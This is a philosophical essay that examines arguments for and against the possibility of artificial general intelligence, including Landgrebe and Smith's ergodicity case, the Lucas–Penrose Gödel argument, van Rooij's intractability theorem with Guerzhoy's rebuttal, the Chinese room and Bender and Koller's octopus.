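Engineers could use less computation than a full rerun of evolution would need. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, and it sometimes favoured less intelligent animals because large brains use a lot of energy. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding these inefficiencies might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they don't know which. Their calculation applies only to rerunning evolution, so it doesn't set a minimum for the computation other methods would need.

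Both arguments assume that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, and our own existence is poor evidence for that. Even if intelligent life arose on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of the planets that have life, the intelligent beings there would still find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, because no one on the planets where intelligence failed to evolve can observe the failure.

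How much this selection effect weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which is unsettled. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, a person should favour hypotheses on which there are more observers. This supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Under rival rules, one has to study the evolutionary record, including the timing of major steps and the traits that evolved more than once. Shulman and Bostrom think the record is compatible with extraordinary luck but rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve. They conclude that the argument should still make us more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

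Luck matters much less to whether AGI is possible in principle. If evolution produced intelligence even once by ordinary physical processes, then physics allows intelligence to arise from unintelligent matter. The argument needs a further premise to show that intelligence could arise in a computer, but it doesn't need to assume that intelligence arises often.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

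In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, maintain that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their central argument is roughly this:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
3. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate model of it.

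Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

To conclude that AGI is impossible, one must add that a machine has to reproduce human intelligence in this sense to be an AGI.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) lists seven marks of complexity from the book. A complex system gains and loses parts, its parts interact in different ways depending on what they are, and several physical forces act in it at once. Energy from outside stops it settling down. Its behaviour depends on context, small differences at the start can lead to large ones later, and it is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. An "adequate" model is one that is accurate enough for its purpose.

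An earlier version of the argument was easier to test. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, so no program can implement one, and that AGI requires emulating human dialogue. A machine that conversed as people do would have refuted them. In 2026 they describe language models as partial models of a complex system, and say these models get syntax mostly right.

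### Peters's gamble

The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic with respect to a quantity if the quantity's average over a long time in one run equals its average across many runs. They take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters.

Everyone starts with $100, and in each round a fair coin multiplies each player's money by 1.5 or 0.6. After one round, half the players have $150 and half have $60, so the average is $105. Average wealth grows by 5% a round.

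Over many rounds, a single player will get about as many heads as tails. One of each multiplies the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% every two rounds, or about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, the expected average is about $13,000, but a player who had 50 heads and 50 tails has about 52 cents. The average is that high because of a very few enormous winners, while almost everyone else loses nearly all their money.

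Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Mathematicians can show that a program that makes few errors on its training examples will also make few on new cases, but only if the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that because human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, the new cases will come from a different distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results on them. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample the behaviour that a machine would have to learn.

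The inference from the gamble to that conclusion has several problems. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone with a calculator can model it completely, as the calculations in the last few paragraphs show. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But then non-ergodicity alone can't put a system beyond mathematics, and their argument has to rest mainly on the other marks of complexity.

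A process can also be non-ergodic without its distribution changing. The coin in the gamble never changes, so a program that learned the odds from the first thousand tosses could rely on them for the next thousand. The argument instead depends on the premise that people's surroundings change in ways that no learning system could keep up with. Those surroundings certainly change, but whether a machine could keep up is the question in dispute.

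Losing the guarantee also doesn't mean that the program will fail. People have no mathematical guarantee that what they learned on old roads will work on new ones, but they usually reach their destinations.

### Coping without a model

Landgrebe and Smith's best objection to the argument from the brain is still that knowing a brain can be simulated doesn't give us the equations or the starting state needed to simulate it. It is hard to see how anyone could ever measure the state of every particle in a brain. But Chalmers requires an emulation to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour, and a brain keeps its general abilities while heat jostles its molecules and cells die, so most of the microscopic detail is probably irrelevant to its intelligence. Nobody knows how much detail would be enough, so it is uncertain when, if ever, emulation will be feasible.

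They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. This is true, but the original brain isn't a predictive model in that sense either. If a simulated brain received the same kinds of input as a real one and responded as well, it would be as intelligent as the person it copied.

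Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. As materialists, they must also hold that a material thing has this ability. An unpredictable environment therefore can't by itself rule out AGI, because people live in the same environment.

Simon asks what it means to say that people cope with complex systems. If it means controlling them as well as accurate models would allow, people don't cope. They can't predict whether it will be raining in their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If coping means getting by in this way, a computer might manage it too, with rules of thumb and statistics. Landgrebe and Smith don't accept that the argument Simon reconstructs is theirs. His question still applies to their claim that brains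 respond "adequately", since a machine shouldn't be held to a higher standard than a person.

AGI need not copy any particular brain. Simon grants for the sake of argument that nobody could predict every choice a given person will make. But nobody can predict which houses a given hurricane will hit either, and a simulated hurricane can still do the kinds of things that hurricanes do. He compares AGI to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that people used to make music even though it couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

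Landgrebe and Smith think that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, because intoxication and brain disease show that even a partial malfunction impairs it. This is good evidence about human brains but weaker evidence about other designs, just as the fact that birds fly badly with damaged feathers doesn't show that aeroplanes need feathers.

According to Simon, the book also makes a quicker argument that any computable model is only a model of a logic system, because the computer running it is a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses the thing that does the modelling with the thing it models. He adds that some programs with simple rules are hard to predict. For example, the Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, and one may have to run it to find out what it will do.

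The remaining premise is that people can't build an intelligent machine without an adequate model of intelligence. Evolution is the obvious counterexample to a general claim of this kind, since it produced the brain without a model. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution took place in a vast complex system that no engineer can recreate. Chalmers acknowledges that possibility, and Shulman and Bostrom's estimates don't rule it out.

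People who train neural networks don't write down a theory of intelligence first either. Landgrebe and Smith regard the trained network itself as a huge implicit model that can capture only regular patterns. They are confident that learning systems can't stay reliable while their surroundings keep changing, and they expect tests with constantly renewed, unfamiliar material to confirm this. Their prediction could be right, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of ergodicity.

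Success on that point wouldn't rule out every machine either. *What Is a Machine?* objects that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind a model trained on data and running on a digital computer, but there are other conceivable ways to make an artificial intelligence. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) treat all machines as logic systems. If that is part of what "machine" means, then an artificial thing that was intelligent but not a logic system wouldn't count as a machine, and the claim that no machine will be intelligent would be partly a matter of definition.

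### In principle and in practice

The argument from the brain makes a strong case that AGI is feasible in principle. It isn't a proof, because the claim that computers can simulate any physical system is a conjecture. But the people who reject AGI most firmly accept that brains are material, and they don't claim to have found a law of nature that forbids simulating one.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim is less clear than the phrase "mathematically impossible" suggests. In their 2026 paper they say that nobody can come to know a complex system's dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable once known. But in the next paragraph they say that processes people cannot model mathematically "are not computable". The first is a claim about what people can find out, while the second sounds like a claim about the processes themselves. Their arguments support the first claim much better than the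 second.

The argument from the brain establishes very little about whether AGI is feasible in practice, since it doesn't provide a method for building one. The fact that evolution produced human intelligence gives some reason for optimism, but it's hard to say how much, because we wouldn't exist to consider the question unless evolution had succeeded, however unlikely that was. Landgrebe and Smith give good reasons to think that nobody will build an AGI by measuring every particle in a brain and solving the equations, but hardly anyone is trying to do that. AI companies train systems on data, and to show that this can't work, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no trained system could handle new situations as well as people do.

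## Claimed proofs that AGI is impossible

Two well-known arguments that machines can't match people rest on theorems, and both are disputed. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 that no computer program can do everything a human mathematician can. In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues proved a theorem of their own and concluded that building human-like AI by learning from data is infeasible. Arguments like these ought to be the easiest to settle, because anyone with the right training can check a proof line by line, and no later discovery can make a correct proof wrong. The critics of Lucas and Penrose accept Gödel's theorem, and a critic of the 2024 proof agrees that it establishes something, but they deny that the theorems support the conclusions drawn about human minds.

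### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, stated precisely enough that a computer can check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that for every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the system can't prove.

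He showed how to construct, for any such system F, a statement G about numbers that means, in code, "F cannot prove this statement". Suppose F did prove G. F can verify its own proofs, so it would also prove that a proof of G exists, which is the negation of G. F would then be inconsistent. So a consistent F can't prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from this. The same reasoning can be carried out within F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G is true". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

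### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it runs like this:

1. Suppose that some program F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that a human mathematician can establish.
2. If F is consistent, F can't prove its Gödel statement G.
3. The mathematician can establish that F is consistent.
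4. Anyone who can establish that F is consistent can establish G.

Therefore the mathematician can establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts the assumption. Since F could be any program, no program matches the mathematician.

Gödel's work supports every step except the claim that the mathematician can establish that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam had pointed this out in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument. The mathematician can certainly prove that *if* F is consistent, G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to show that F is consistent, and Putnam thought this unlikely if F were very complicated. A program that reproduced everything a mathematician can establish would surely be very complicated.

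Mathematicians have proved some formal systems consistent, but only with assumptions that go beyond the system. If F contained everything the mathematician could establish, she would have no such assumptions to use, and by the second incompleteness theorem she could not prove F consistent. She could prove it only if she were not equivalent to F, which is what Lucas and Penrose were trying to show. Brcic and Yampolskiy list a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb. In their summary, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that it is sound, which means that whatever it proves is true.

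History also gives little reason to think that mathematicians can simply see that their reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from logical laws he considered beyond doubt. In 1902, when the second volume of the work was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the laws led to a contradiction.

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley made fun of Lucas's argument with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so without contradiction. That doesn't show that the rest of us have a mental power Lucas lacked.

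### Penrose's answer

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf concluded that the argument that people aren't machines shows only, roughly, that if I am a machine, I can't know both which machine I am and that it is consistent. This limits what a machine can know about itself, but it doesn't rule out AGI, because an engineer could build a machine that reasoned as well as she did even if she couldn't prove that it was consistent.

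*Paradigms for computation*, an essay on how people have thought about the limits of computers, quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure". They might therefore be using an unsound procedure, or a sound one that nobody can know to be sound. Penrose argued against both possibilities in *Shadows of the Mind*. He argued that mathematicians make mistakes but can recognise and correct them, so an unsound procedure can't be guiding them. An unknowable procedure would have had to come from natural selection, and he doubted that selection would have equipped our ancestors for abstract mathematics that was no use to them.

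These answers might be right, but they are claims about psychology and evolution, so they lack the certainty of Gödel's theorem. The evolutionary one is also fairly weak. People didn't evolve to play chess either, and a general ability to reason could have evolved for other purposes and also worked for mathematics.

Penrose also offered a more elaborate argument that was meant to assume less. Chalmers replied in 1995 that it still assumed we know our own reasoning is sound, and that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not we are computers. The logician Solomon Feferman, who shared some of Penrose's doubts about computational theories of the mind, found technical errors in Penrose's use of logic and didn't think correcting them would make his case succeed.

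People still use Lucas and Penrose's argument. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) cites them for the view that human mathematical insight goes beyond what algorithms can do. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) reports that people sometimes apply the argument to language models.

Even if the Gödel argument worked, it would show only that for each program there is a statement about numbers that a mathematician can establish and the program can't prove. That wouldn't make AGI impossible, because a machine could match people at most cognitive tasks without being able to prove that statement. Penrose thinks the missing ability is understanding, which people use in everyday life as well as in mathematics, but this is a further premise that doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem.

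### Learning human behaviour as a mathematical problem

Unlike Lucas and Penrose, van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking is computation. But they claim that learning a human-like program from data is intractable.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, where n is the size of the input. With n = 100, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10<sup>30</sup>. A problem is NP-hard if a method that solves it fast, in this sense, would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, a huge class that includes many scheduling and routing problems. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), NP-hardness became enough to regard a problem as intractable. Most computer scientists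 believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it, so intractability results based on NP-hardness depend on an unproved assumption.

The imaginary engineer of the 2024 paper, Dr. Ingenia, faces a problem called AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n zeros and ones, and a behaviour b is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of those that a person might display in situation s. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of situation and behaviour as she likes from a distribution D. She has to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A such that

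Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the algorithm does something a person might do, when the situation comes from D. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking behaviours at random. The term ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm must beat chance, and it can be as small as 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed d. Suppose there are 16 possible behaviours, 4 of which are human-like in each situation. Chance is then 25%, and with n = 100 and d = 2, an algorithm that picked a human-like behaviour 25.01% of the time would pass. Dr. Ingenia's own probability of success, δ(n), also only has to be at least a similarly small amount.

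Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who has perfect data, can use any method, and knows that a suitable algorithm exists. The algorithm may also be quick to run, so any difficulty comes from finding it. They argue that if her problem is still intractable, the real-world problem must be at least as hard.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues say has no special connection to human cognition. Someone can draw pairs (x, y) from a distribution, where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. They also have a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

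- Some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x perfectly.
- No program of length at most k predicts y correctly with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup>, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which case holds. In the second case, the excess over one half shrinks very quickly as n grows. If c is 1/2, the excess is about a tenth of a percentage point at n = 100 and less than 10<sup>-30</sup> at n = 10,000.

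Telling perfect prediction from guesswork can be hard because a short program can produce output that looks random to anyone who doesn't have the program. Much of modern encryption works this way. Finding out whether such a program exists can be extremely hard, and Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable in this sense.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, call each x a "situation" and each y a "behaviour", and set K equal to k. One of the two behaviours is right, so chance is one half. Run M on samples many times, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best.

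If a perfect program exists, M has a small but real chance on each run of finding a program that clearly beats one half. Repeating the runs makes success likely. For example, if M succeeds once in 100 runs on average, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no short program beats guesswork, the tests will show that too. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That problem is intractable, so no such M exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

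They claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". In their view, any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like only until somebody tests it properly. Building the mind in pieces wouldn't help, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole. The Dutch technology publication Computable reported that there would never be enough computing power to create human-level AGI by machine learning.

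### Which distribution?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy disputed the proof's use of the symbol D. He lists the critique as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe D as the distribution of human behaviour when they explain the problem, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample in a reasonable time. The appendix to their paper requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution". This requirement is necessary because the proof applies M to the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which nobody claims are records of human behaviour. If M works only on human behaviour, it might fail on these data. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof wouldn't reach a contradiction.

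If D in the theorem is an arbitrary distribution, the proof can work, and it shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. If D is instead the distribution of human behaviour, the theorem would be a remarkable result about AGI, but the proof doesn't establish it.

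Every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but it doesn't follow that they all fail on the same one, let alone that human behaviour is that one. Similarly, every lockpick fails on some lock, but that doesn't mean they all fail on the lock on your front door. To reach their conclusion about AGI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that every fast learning method fails on human behaviour.

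The proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and her colleagues treat this restriction as significant. But it still allows endless patterns that have nothing to do with people, including strings that no person would be likely to produce.

### An argument that proves too much

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument contains a mistake without locating it. If we replace "human behaviour" throughout with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, every mathematical step stays the same. The argument would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012.

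ImageNet may have been a fluke, so he gives a simpler example. Suppose a program has to learn to tell bright images from dark ones, where an image is bright if its average intensity is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is one of the easiest things to learn. But the only fact the argument uses about human behaviour is that it comes from a distribution a computer can sample, and the pairs of image and label do too. So if the argument shows that learning human behaviour is intractable, it also shows that learning to tell bright from dark is intractable.

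Philosophers say such an argument proves too much. In the eleventh century, Anselm argued that God must exist because the greatest conceivable being would be less great if it didn't exist. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. He showed that at least one step in Anselm's argument was wrong without having to identify which.

One can answer an objection of this kind by finding a relevant difference between the two cases. An obvious candidate is that judging brightness is one narrow task, whereas people can deal with an unlimited range of situations, as van Rooij and colleagues stress. The difference is real, but their proof doesn't use it. Using it would take a new proof, which would have to show that this open-endedness makes human behaviour hard to learn.

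Children are also a problem for the conclusion. They learn to behave like the people around them in a few years, and van Rooij and colleagues grant that their thinking is computation. Evolution gave children brains suited to the job, but Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one that starts with whatever a newborn's brain contains. Nobody knows how to write such a method down, but the theorem was supposed to rule it out.

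### Worst cases and particular cases

Complexity theorists usually study the worst case. A problem is intractable if no fast method solves every instance of it, but many instances may still be easy. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the stronger claim that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions.

Guerzhoy illustrates the point with the satisfiability problem, or SAT. For example, the host of a party might set conditions such as "Ann or Bob or Carol must come" and "Ann or Dan must stay away", and the problem is to decide whether any guest list meets them all. SAT is NP-hard in general, and with a few hundred conditions there can be far too many possible guest lists to check one by one.

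If each condition mentions only two people, however, the problem is tractable. This version is called 2-SAT. "Ann or Bob must come" means that if Ann doesn't come, Bob must, and that if Bob doesn't come, Ann must. Each condition gives two such implications, and a computer can follow the chains of implications to check whether they force someone both to come and to stay away. Every 2-SAT problem is also a SAT problem, so it would be wrong to conclude that a 2-SAT problem is intractable because SAT is NP-hard.

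Similarly, learning from examples is intractable in general, but the special structure of human behaviour might make it easy enough to learn. A record of human chess moves, for example, has to reflect the rules of chess. The structure might also not help, and the theorem doesn't establish whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

This also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's problem is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution, when a real engineer only needs one that works for human behavior. As Guerzhoy says, nobody has shown that the first change outweighs the second, so the real problem could be easier than hers.

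Complexity theory is in any case an awkward tool for questions about a single target. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that there is an algorithm A that produces human behaviour. Then a trivial "learning method" that ignores the data and prints A also exists, and it would run very fast. Nobody can use it, because nobody knows A, but the theory measures how long a method takes to run, not how long people take to think of it.

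### Inductive bias

A real learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others, so it doesn't search blindly through all possible programs. Without such a bias, it couldn't learn anything.

Suppose three switches control a lamp in some unknown way. The switches have eight possible settings, and the lamp can be on or off for each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. After you have tried seven settings, exactly two rules fit what you saw, and they disagree about whether the lamp will be on for the last one. If all 256 rules were equally likely to begin with, you could only guess. But suppose the lamp has been on exactly when the left switch was on. Most people would expect that to continue, because they prefer simple rules. They would usually be right about real lamps, though the seven observations don't guarantee it.

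The No Free Lunch theorems generalise this example. As Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise them, all learning methods perform equally well when every possible learning problem is equally likely. A method can do better than others only on problems that suit its bias, and it must do worse on the rest.

Image recognition is an example of how a suitable bias can help. A convolutional network, the type that first did well on ImageNet, applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. This works for photographs because a cat in the left corner looks much like a cat in the right one. It would work badly if the meaning of each dot depended on its position in some arbitrary way. Far more pictures of that kind are possible than natural photographs, but people don't need a program to recognise them.

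The proof covers methods with any inductive bias, so Guerzhoy doesn't think that neglecting bias is its mistake. But once D is restricted to human behaviour, repairing the proof requires ruling out a bias that suits that behaviour. He doesn't claim that such a bias exists, or that people will find it if it does. He also says that he hasn't proved the opposite of the original conclusion, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

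### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some feature that makes it hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers the suggestion that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose output no learner could predict. In one-time pad encryption, for example, a person combines a message with a secret random key of the same length, and nobody who lacks the key can predict the result. So people can do something that no machine could learn to predict from examples.

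But another person couldn't predict it either, and nobody would say they lacked general intelligence. The example works only because it leaves the key out of the data. Guerzhoy adds that people rarely carry out long algorithms in their heads. They use pen and paper, and he notes that the task may become much easier to learn if the written steps are in the training data. Repairing the proof this way would require finding behaviour that is both unlearnable and important for intelligence.

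His 2026 paper adds an argument against claims that producing beings with human-level language is intractable for any physical process. The Earth produced such beings, so if producing them is intractable, he argues, either the widespread belief about NP-hard problems is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. He thinks someone forced to choose should doubt the belief. But the observation selection effect that weakens other arguments from evolution weakens this one too. And van Rooij and colleagues don't need so strong a claim, because evolution didn't produce people by studying records of human behaviour.

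### From the formal object to people

Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even the Ingenia theorem's low standard, which would support the theorem. They add that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. The first claim is hard to believe if one takes the standard literally. Suppose a situation is a typed question and a behaviour is any string of 200 characters. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so choosing at random would almost never produce a reply a person might give. A chatbot that gave a sensible reply to one question in ten would beat chance by almost ten percentage points.

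They could answer that typed questions are only a small part of human life, and that their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. But a theorem about growth doesn't specify how complex a situation must be before a given system fails, so people have to find out by testing systems on harder and harder situations. If every apparent success counts as proof that the test was too easy, no result could count against the claim that the theorem applies to AI.

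Readers who check only the mathematics can miss this. In *AI and ML*, a post to the Humanist Discussion Group, a reader who was not especially comfortable with complexity theory drew attention to the claim and reported finding no fault in the proof. The reader could have been right about every line, because the fault Guerzhoy found is that D changes meaning between the proof and the conclusion about AGI.

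Something similar happens in the argument of Lucas and Penrose, which uses a formal system to represent a mathematician whose consistency we can't verify. Brcic and Yampolskiy found another example in the claim that advanced AI systems will be unexplainable. They list it as unproved and note that it treats an explanation as a proof, but most everyday explanations aren't proofs.

Putting an argument in mathematical form is still useful. Van Rooij and colleagues stated their assumptions exactly, so Guerzhoy could identify where their conclusion went beyond their proof. He also translated other well-known objections to language models into the same terms. Many, including some that seemed to be about what computers can do in principle, turned out to be claims that such models can't learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. None came with a sound proof. He expects that any demonstration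 of a human-level language system will come before a proof that such a system is possible.

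## Thought experiments about understanding, and the evidence from language models

Two thought experiments are better known than any of these proofs. People use one, about a man in a locked room, to argue that running a program can never amount to understanding a language, and the other, about an octopus, to argue that nothing can learn what language means from text alone. Whether tests of machines can count for or against such an argument depends on what it rules out. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so a single black swan refutes it. If an argument rules out nothing that a machine might do, no test of machines can refute or support it.

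### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980), who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending stories with questions about them, and he is sending back answers. Even if the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

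Searle was responding to claims about programs of the 1970s that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers said that the program literally understood the story. Searle's argument against them is roughly this:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
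2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man doesn't understand Chinese.

Therefore running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument is valid, and hardly anyone thinks the man understands Chinese. The objection Searle calls the systems reply is that the man is one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese.

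Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The system would then be just a part of him, so Searle says it couldn't understand Chinese either.

That last step doesn't follow. A laptop can't by itself run a game written for a 1980s console, but an emulator on the laptop can. Similarly, the process that the man carries out in his head might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle considered this version too, and objected that the only reason to believe it is that the man gives the right answers, when whether right answers are enough is the question in dispute. He is right that the systems reply doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese, but it does show that his argument hasn't ruled this out.

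He treats simulated brains the same way. He imagines the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything. So he would accept that a computer could simulate a brain, but deny that the simulation understood what it was doing.

Searle's argument doesn't rule out any behaviour, because he stipulates that the answers are perfect. A machine could count as AGI and he could still say that it understood nothing. He grants that if we met a robot that behaved like a person, it would be rational to think it had a mind until we learned it was only following a program.

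The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument as an attempt to show that digital computers can never understand language or think. Searle's claim in 1980 was narrower. He said that machines can obviously think, since people are machines, and that materials other than neurons might also produce understanding. He called this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But Searle doesn't allow anyone to detect understanding by what it produces, which is how chemists can detect photosynthesis.

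An argument can be correct even if it rules out no possible observation. The statement "No prime number above 2 is even" rules out none, and people accept it because they can prove it. People also have to judge the Chinese room argument by its premises, and benchmark scores have no bearing on those.

### The octopus

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a riskier claim than Searle, who assumed that someone could shuffle symbols perfectly without understanding them. They think a system that had learned only from text would eventually make mistakes that showed it didn't understand.

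"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. It defines meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker uses it to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. It uses "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of symbols.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

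Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O can't build one, because O has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages, so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help. In premises:

1. Meaning connects forms with things outside language.
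2. Data that consist only of form don't contain enough information about those connections.
3. No system can learn what its data don't contain enough information about.

Therefore no system can learn meaning from form alone.

Most of the dispute is about how much information text contains. People write about ropes and coconuts partly because of how real ropes and coconuts behave, so the patterns in their messages reflect the world as well as the language. A learner that looked for the simplest explanation of those patterns might infer something like the islands. In *Occam’s Razor and Bender and Koller’s Octopus*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) recommends that students work through the natural objections to Bender and Koller's paper. His *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* adds that the history of physics is evidence about whether a machine with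 a suitable inductive bias could learn to predict physical processes. Whether such learning can succeed depends on what our universe is like, so a thought experiment can't rule it out.

Bender and Koller also point out that children learn language by interacting with people. They cite a study that mentions Dutch children who chose to watch German television and didn't learn German. But television shows pictures along with the words, so those children had more than form to learn from, and their failure can't show that a lack of pictures or objects was the problem. It suggests that children need interaction, but a machine might not learn as children do.

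Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller make a prediction. They write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", although "sufficiently sensitive" leaves room to say that any test a system passes wasn't sensitive enough.

### GPT-2 and the bear

Bender and Koller tried the bear example on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. In an appendix, they print its first five continuations of a story in which a man calls for help and a survivalist replies. In one, the survivalist told him to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, wait until the bear had gone and then give her all the sticks. In another, the survivalist told him to put the sticks over his head, so that his heart would stop and he would feel no fear. Bender and Koller thought GPT-2 had learned which words tend to occur near "bear" and "sticks", but not what the words mean.

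They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

A few weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper, OpenAI published results that contradicted that last claim. Its model GPT-3 was also trained only to predict text but was much larger, and after seeing a few worked examples, it could usually add two three-digit numbers. One can reply that sums follow patterns in text and so don't require meaning, but Bender and Koller had chosen arithmetic because they thought it required interpreting language in terms of something outside it.

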